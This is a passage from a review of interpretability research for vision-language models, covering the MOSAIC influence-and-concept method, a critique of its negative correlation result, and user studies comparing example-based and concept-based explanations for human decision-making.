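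The shares add up to 0, although the influence is $-1$. They also don't always equal the effect of removing a latent. Without "ski pants", the photograph would have no influence on the astronaut, so removing this latent changes the influence by twice the estimated share. For "snow", the estimate happens to be exact. Yu and colleagues recognise that influence doesn't split neatly among latents, and the method offers only a first-order approximation. The shares may still rank latents sensibly, but presenting them as percentages of an example's influence would be wrong.

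### How MOSAIC connects examples, concepts and regions

Yao and colleagues' extension, MOSAIC, aims to produce explanations of the form "this training example affected the answer through this concept, which appears in this phrase and this part of the picture". It has four parts.

1. A shared SAE. A single Top-K SAE with 8,192 latents processes both image and text tokens at one layer of the language model, with up to 128 latents active per token. The model's upper layers receive the SAE's reconstruction. A penalty discourages latents from activating together, since an analyst can't easily divide influence between two latents that always do.
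2. Region sparsity. MOSAIC groups image patches into regions and penalises latents that spread over many of them, much like Liao and colleagues' structured SAE. It also corrects for the size of each region, so that a latent covering a whole bus costs no more than one covering a whole bottle.
3. Phrase-region alignment. For each phrase, MOSAIC finds the region of the picture that receives the most attention from it inside the original VLM. Training then makes the phrase and that region use similar latents.
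4. Influence. MOSAIC shortlists training examples by the dot product between their gradients and the query's, then computes their influence with EK-FAC. It calculates each latent's share separately at every token and adds up the shares within each phrase or region.

The third part uses a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that each phrase's match is the region chosen by attention and its non-matches are the other regions of the same picture.

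Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, fine-tuning each on three tasks. In VizWiz, the model captions photographs taken by blind people. In CheXpert, it judges whether a finding is present in a chest X-ray, and in GQA, it answers questions about the objects in a picture and their relations. For a VizWiz photograph of a medicine bottle, the most influential training examples showed cough medicine and similar containers. Their influence passed through latents for medicine, bottles and the wooden surface under the object.

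A chest X-ray gives a better idea of what the combination can add. The model was asked about edema, which is fluid in the lungs, while the question in the most influential training example was about a different finding, consolidation. That example's report described congestion in the blood vessels of the lungs, which is closely related to edema, though the example looks like a mistake when seen alone. Yao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the explanations make sense.

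### Are the latents better, and do they matter?

If inserting the SAE changed the model's behaviour, the rest of the explanation would be irrelevant. At the chosen layers, inserting it had little effect. For example, Gemma's accuracy on GQA fell from 59.1% to 58.7%. But with the SAE at layer 12 instead of 19, accuracy was 33.2%, lower than before fine-tuning.

The latents also became more local. On GQA with Qwen, the share of image patches on which a latent activated fell from 0.688 with an ordinary SAE to 0.120. This mostly confirms that the region penalty worked. A more independent test removed a latent from the patches where it was active and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the word most associated with that latent. On VizWiz with Qwen, after subtracting the effect of removing a similar-sized control latent, the effect was 8.4% of that of removing all the image's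 latents, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary SAE. With region sparsity alone it was only 1.2%, so a latent can be compact and still have little effect on the prediction of its word.

The main evidence for the influence scores comes from removing latents. Yao and colleagues added up each latent's influence across the shortlisted training examples, removed the highest-ranked latents, and checked whether the answer changed. On GQA with Gemma, removing the top 256 latents changed 38.3% of answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 latents with the highest activation. Keeping only the top 64 latents preserved the original answer in 75.0% of cases, compared with 48.3% for ranking by activation. Results on the other tasks were similar.

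So the ranking clearly finds latents that the model's answer depends on, but it is much less clear that the training examples contribute to this. The influence calculation includes the gradient of the loss on the query, while none of the alternatives (activation, frequency of activation and random choice) uses a gradient. Dreyer and colleagues found with CLIP that gradients alone help. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports that latents chosen with the help of gradients were better than the baseline's latents at steering a language model toward answering a different question, though the best score was only 10.2%.

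The missing baseline is therefore each latent's activation in the query multiplied by the gradient of the answer, which needs no training data. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen training examples would also be a useful control. If the resulting latents changed nearly as many answers, the 38.3% would be evidence about how the model uses its latents, not about where it learned to use them.

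### What does a correlation of −0.8 mean?

Yao and colleagues also removed the image from each query and recalculated the influence scores. The rankings with and without the image had correlations of 0.543 to 0.795 for latents and −0.797 to −0.564 for training examples. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence changes which training examples support an answer more than it changes which concepts carry the influence.

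Taken literally, a correlation of −0.797 would mean that the examples that matter most with the image tend to matter least without it. This would be strange, because if removing the image only made the influence scores unrelated, the correlation should be about zero.

The explanation probably lies in the shortlists. MOSAIC makes a new shortlist for each version of the query, and the correlation covers every training example that appears on either list. An example that is missing from one list has no influence score there, and presumably counts as zero. Suppose the list with the image contains A, B and C, with influences of size 3, 2 and 1, and the list without it contains D, E and F, with the same sizes:

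| Training example | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The rank correlation is −0.87, even though no example has a real score in both columns. As lists that don't overlap get longer, the correlation approaches −0.86. This calculation therefore produces a strongly negative value whenever the two lists have little in common.

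The real lists did have little in common. In these results, overlap means the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on either:

| Task and model | Overlap | Correlation, all listed examples | Correlation, examples on both lists | Correlation, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | −0.564 | 0.260 | 0.599 |
| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | −0.755 | 0.183 | 0.543 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | −0.793 | 0.279 | 0.584 |
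| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | −0.774 | −0.063 | 0.571 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | −0.606 | 0.570 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | −0.797 | 0.850 | 0.795 |

The two settings with the most overlap have the weakest negative correlations, as this explanation predicts. Among examples on both lists, the correlation is positive in five of the six settings and close to zero in the other. Yao and colleagues note that removing the image most consistently changes which examples get onto the list. That finding is solid, since the lists never overlapped by more than 15%. But these results give no evidence that the image reverses the order of influence.

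The contrast with latents is also weaker than it looks. Both latent rankings cover the same 8,192 latents, so no latent can be missing from either one, and any latents with almost no influence in either condition would raise the correlation. A fairer comparison would calculate influence for one fixed set of training examples, both with and without the image. Even then, removing the image might change the scores simply because the models were fine-tuned on questions with images, and a question without one is an unusual input.

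### The parts that remain untested

MOSAIC traces answers only to the fine-tuning data, and only through the parameters above the SAE, so it can't attribute any part of an answer to pretraining. Both models have only about 2 billion parameters, which Yao and colleagues say is close to the limit for their single GPU.

The link between phrases and regions depends on the model's attention. If the model attends most to the hand holding a bottle when it processes the word "bottle", MOSAIC will train its latents to connect the word with the hand. The explanation will then show a phrase and a region that share a latent partly because training forced them to. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the attention signal may be noisy. People could check it, at least for ordinary photographs, by outlining the objects that phrases refer to.

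The choice of curvature approximation can also change which examples appear. When Yao and colleagues tried an iterative solver with the exact curvature, runs of 10 and 160 steps gave top-ten lists with no training examples in common. A simpler approximation produced very stable rankings, but mainly because it barely changed the query's gradient, so it was close to having no curvature correction. EK-FAC closely matched the exact calculation in small test cases. It also seems to handle the large number of image tokens, which make up about 93% of a VizWiz sequence. Giving image and text equal weight in the curvature made the top-ranked latents less important to the model's captions.

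None of this tests whether the named training examples affected the answer. Yao and colleagues list validation by retraining as future work, which should be feasible because fine-tuning a model of this size takes fairly little compute. They could remove the examples whose influence on an answer supposedly passes through the "bottle" latent, fine-tune again, and see whether the answer changes. To test the concept as well, they could run the same SAE on the new model and check whether "bottle" affects the answer less than before while "wooden surface" affects it about as much. They would probably have to remove many examples at once, since Konz and colleagues' concepts remained after 10,000 images were removed.

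## Do examples help people more than concept labels do?

A correct explanation of a model isn't necessarily useful to the people who read it. Researchers have looked for at least four different benefits:

- People like the explanation or find it easy to understand.
- They can predict what the model will output.
- They can catch the model's errors.
- They make better decisions with the model's help.

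An explanation can help people predict a model's answer without helping them judge whether it is correct. For example, someone may correctly predict that a classifier will label a bird "Caspian tern" without knowing whether it is one. Catching more of the model's errors can also lead to worse decisions if people reject more correct answers too. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 photographs, so someone who accepts every answer makes 80 correct decisions. If an explanation leads her to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers but also 15 of the 80 right ones, she makes only 75 correct decisions.

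Many studies of concepts test only whether people understand them, not whether understanding them helps people with anything else. Pach and colleagues tested understanding with sets of top-activating images. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted part of a picture to one of five candidate concepts. The 72 participants in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) picked out the image that didn't belong and named the concept in a word or two. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were.

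### Predicting a classifier from its neighbours

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether similar examples help people predict a classifier's answers. The classifier judged whether pictures were about baseball. For each of 60 pictures, 149 online participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual answer. After the first 20 pictures, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours.

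In the last block of 20, this group predicted 14.3 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the group without neighbours. The difference is statistically clear, but the classifier was right about 14 pictures in every block, so anyone who always expected it to be right would have scored about 14. The neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and hurt when most didn't. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often came from the other class, so neighbours might help more in ordinary use.

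Seeing neighbours also made people label the pictures less accurately. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% of the pictures correctly before seeing any, then 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of those who saw neighbours gave the right answer, compared with 99% of those who didn't. Some participants may have mixed up the two questions and answered for the classifier. But if neighbours do change people's judgments, a person who sees them is no longer an independent check on the model.

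### Examples that persuade people to accept mistakes

In two other studies, people accepted or rejected a classifier's label for a bird, when about half of the labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study of matching image parts compared several classifiers and their explanations, with about 60 people per method. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a single classifier and 60 people in total. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and 27 saw one neighbour from each of the classifier's top five classes.

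| Study and explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| 2022: nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| 2022: neighbours with matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| PCNN: neighbours from the predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| PCNN: neighbours from five likely classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

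In the 2022 study, people shown plain neighbours accepted more of both the right and the wrong labels than people shown no explanation. Each group saw the decisions of a different classifier, so part of the difference may come from the pictures. The effect of marking the matching parts is clearer, because when Nguyen and colleagues hid the marks but kept the same classifier and neighbours, overall accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%.

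The marks made no significant difference on ImageNet. People given no explanation did best there, with 81.6% of decisions correct, compared with 75.8% for people shown plain neighbours. ImageNet mostly shows familiar objects, and people who can already recognise an object have little to gain from seeing five more examples of it.

Neighbours from the predicted class are persuasive even when the class is wrong, because the search picks the most similar images in that class. Suppose a photograph of an elegant tern has a similarity of 0.90 to the nearest Caspian tern and 0.93 to the nearest elegant tern. If the classifier predicts "Caspian tern", five pictures of Caspian terns will all look like good matches. The reader can discover the mistake only if the five pictures shown include the elegant tern, which matches better.

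The rival examples also made people more doubtful in general, since they rejected more of the right labels. But the examples helped them tell right labels from wrong ones, too. People accepted right labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when shown neighbours from the predicted class, and 29 points more often when shown examples from rival classes. If they had just rejected more labels at random, this difference would have shrunk.

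Whether this leads to better decisions depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If $e$ is its error rate, $a$ the share of right labels that people accept and $r$ the share of wrong labels that they reject, the share of correct decisions is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,r$$

The classifier in the PCNN study mislabels only 11.4% of birds. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, they would decide correctly 83% of the time with neighbours from the predicted class and 76% with neighbours from rival classes. Accepting every label would be correct 89% of the time. Rival examples do better only when the classifier is wrong more than 29% of the time. These figures are rough, because people would probably reject fewer labels if they knew that errors were rare.

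Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study has a similar complication. Marked parts helped people judge individual labels, but the classifier that produces the marks is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. The study calculated the accuracy of teams in which the classifier handles the birds it is confident about and people judge the rest. A team would reach 86.3% with the part-marking classifier and 87.5% with ResNet-50 and no explanation.

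### What concept labels do for decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 363 people judge whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 others tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person saw 10 items. Some also saw a concept bottleneck model's label, which was right for 8 of the 10, and some saw which of six named concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest". A final group could correct the concepts and see whether the label changed.

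| Correct decisions | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts that people could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The concepts raised accuracy by only 2 to 4 points over the label alone, and none of these differences was significant. They did help people catch errors in the email task. When the model's label was wrong, people made the right decision 68% of the time with concepts, compared with 55% with only the label.

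About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. In the sparrow task, those who did made correct decisions 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who had only the label. They may have been more motivated to begin with, though leaving out the inactive participants made no difference in the email task. Even though they made better decisions, the active participants gave the model lower ratings than the label-only group did for whether it could outperform a novice.

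These concepts had important advantages over discovered ones. Bogani and colleagues chose six from existing annotations and, for the birds, checked that they were visible in the pictures. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents whose names may be wrong, so 2 to 4 points is probably an optimistic estimate for an explanation based on those latents. The accuracies also can't be compared with those in the PCNN study, which had 200 species to confuse and in which half the labels were wrong.

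Discovered concepts can help people predict what a model will do, as CRAFT's did for huskies and wolves. But many concept explanations show only images and don't name the concept, and people may not notice what the images have in common. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's verdict on whether each trespasser was in danger. Five other images illustrated what the AI had supposedly based its verdict on. If all five had the same background as the original picture, the AI was probably relying on the background, which has nothing to do with danger.

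Participants rated the AI about equally on a 100-point scale whether the background stayed the same (55.0) or varied (53.6). Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and 14 preferred an unchanging one, even though an instruction video had warned them about images that are too similar. The label "background" might have made the problem obvious, but the experiment didn't include labels.

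### Direct comparisons

Two studies from 2022 compared concepts with examples directly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could find out what a classifier relied on. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs. The classifier also used the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks, but its answers didn't depend systematically on the background or the animals' posture. Participants judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

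Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw 50 example images sorted by how certain the classifier was of each animal, and answered correctly 80.8% of the time. Another group saw 50 images that illustrated automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted, and answered correctly 32.2% of the time. A third group, which saw images altered to change the classifier's answer, scored 84.5%.

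The concepts were misleading, since 81% of the people who saw them thought the background mattered. Highlighting a region can't show whether the animal's colour or its shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels. The concepts also had no names and correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (between 0.21 and 0.34), whereas the sorted examples showed the output directly. This is strong evidence for sorted examples over highlighted regions, but we can conclude little from it about accurate concept labels or nearest neighbours.

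In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online participants which of four scene classes a model would choose for a picture. Some groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts they could see, and a formula turned their marks into a score for each class. The remaining group saw 10 pictures that the model had assigned to each class.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
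|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Examples | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers calculated accuracy for concepts from the class with the highest score, not from the participants' final guesses. They used only pictures for which correct marks would have led to the right class, so accuracy could have reached 100%, and every error came from participants who missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there.

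The advantage of concepts over examples is too small to be convincing. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point difference between the 8-concept group and the examples group has a standard error of about 7 points. Examples also took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, partly because 82% of people preferred 8, 16 or 32 when given a choice of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses this limit and cites 8 concepts as the most accurate number. However, accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between 8 and 32 concepts, which is far too little to single out 8. The better argument for a short list is that people recognise more of its concepts and need less time.

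### Free-text answers

All of these studies involve a choice between fixed classes. No published study seems to have tested whether examples help people judge a VLM's free-text answers, although some research comes close.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) proposed explaining an answer about a picture with a counterexample, a similar picture for which the model would give a different answer to the same question, which resembles showing a rival class. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used examples to teach people about a model in advance. About half of the participants correctly learned where a text question-answering system made mistakes, and those participants then performed better. Mozannar and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which seven hand-picked examples helped people detect the failures of a system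 that answered questions about pictures.

More recent work has tested written explanations. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants who could not see the pictures judged whether a VLM's answers were correct, using the VLM's explanations and scores for the quality of those explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions about census and student data more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation.

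A study of examples for free-text answers could show every participant the same pictures, questions and answers, and vary only the explanation:

- no explanation
- training examples that support the model's answer
- training examples for the model's answer and for its likely alternatives
- concept labels
- concept labels with an example of each
- randomly chosen examples

The random examples would show whether any effect comes just from having more to look at. This control matters because *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted a classifier's output less accurately with uninformative heatmaps than with no explanation.

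Free text has no list of rival classes, so the researchers would need another source of alternatives. They could generate several answers from the model, group those that mean the same, and find training examples for each group. For the astronaut, "clearing snow" might come with a picture of someone shovelling, and "collecting rocks" with a picture of a geologist. An answer can also be partly right, so participants should mark the wrong words instead of accepting or rejecting the whole sentence.

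The questions should be hard for the participants, for example about unfamiliar birds or plants, because otherwise they could answer just by looking at the picture. Participants should give their own answer before and after seeing the explanation, to measure the effect that Glasgow and colleagues found. The researchers should report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, so that others can calculate the benefit for a model with a different error rate. They could also test how well people predict the model by asking what it would say if the question changed, and wait until the end to ask how much people liked the explanation.

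The number of people a study needs depends on how much participants differ. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 study, where each person judged 30 pictures, the standard deviation was about 8 points. With that spread, about 40 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study with 10 pictures per person, it would take nearly 400 people per group.

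*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) suggests using multimodal models as a cheaper substitute for human study participants. One of its prompts gives the model two nearest neighbours from the training data as the explanation. Such models could help researchers find confusing instructions before recruiting anyone, but researchers would still have to check that people respond to the examples as the models do.
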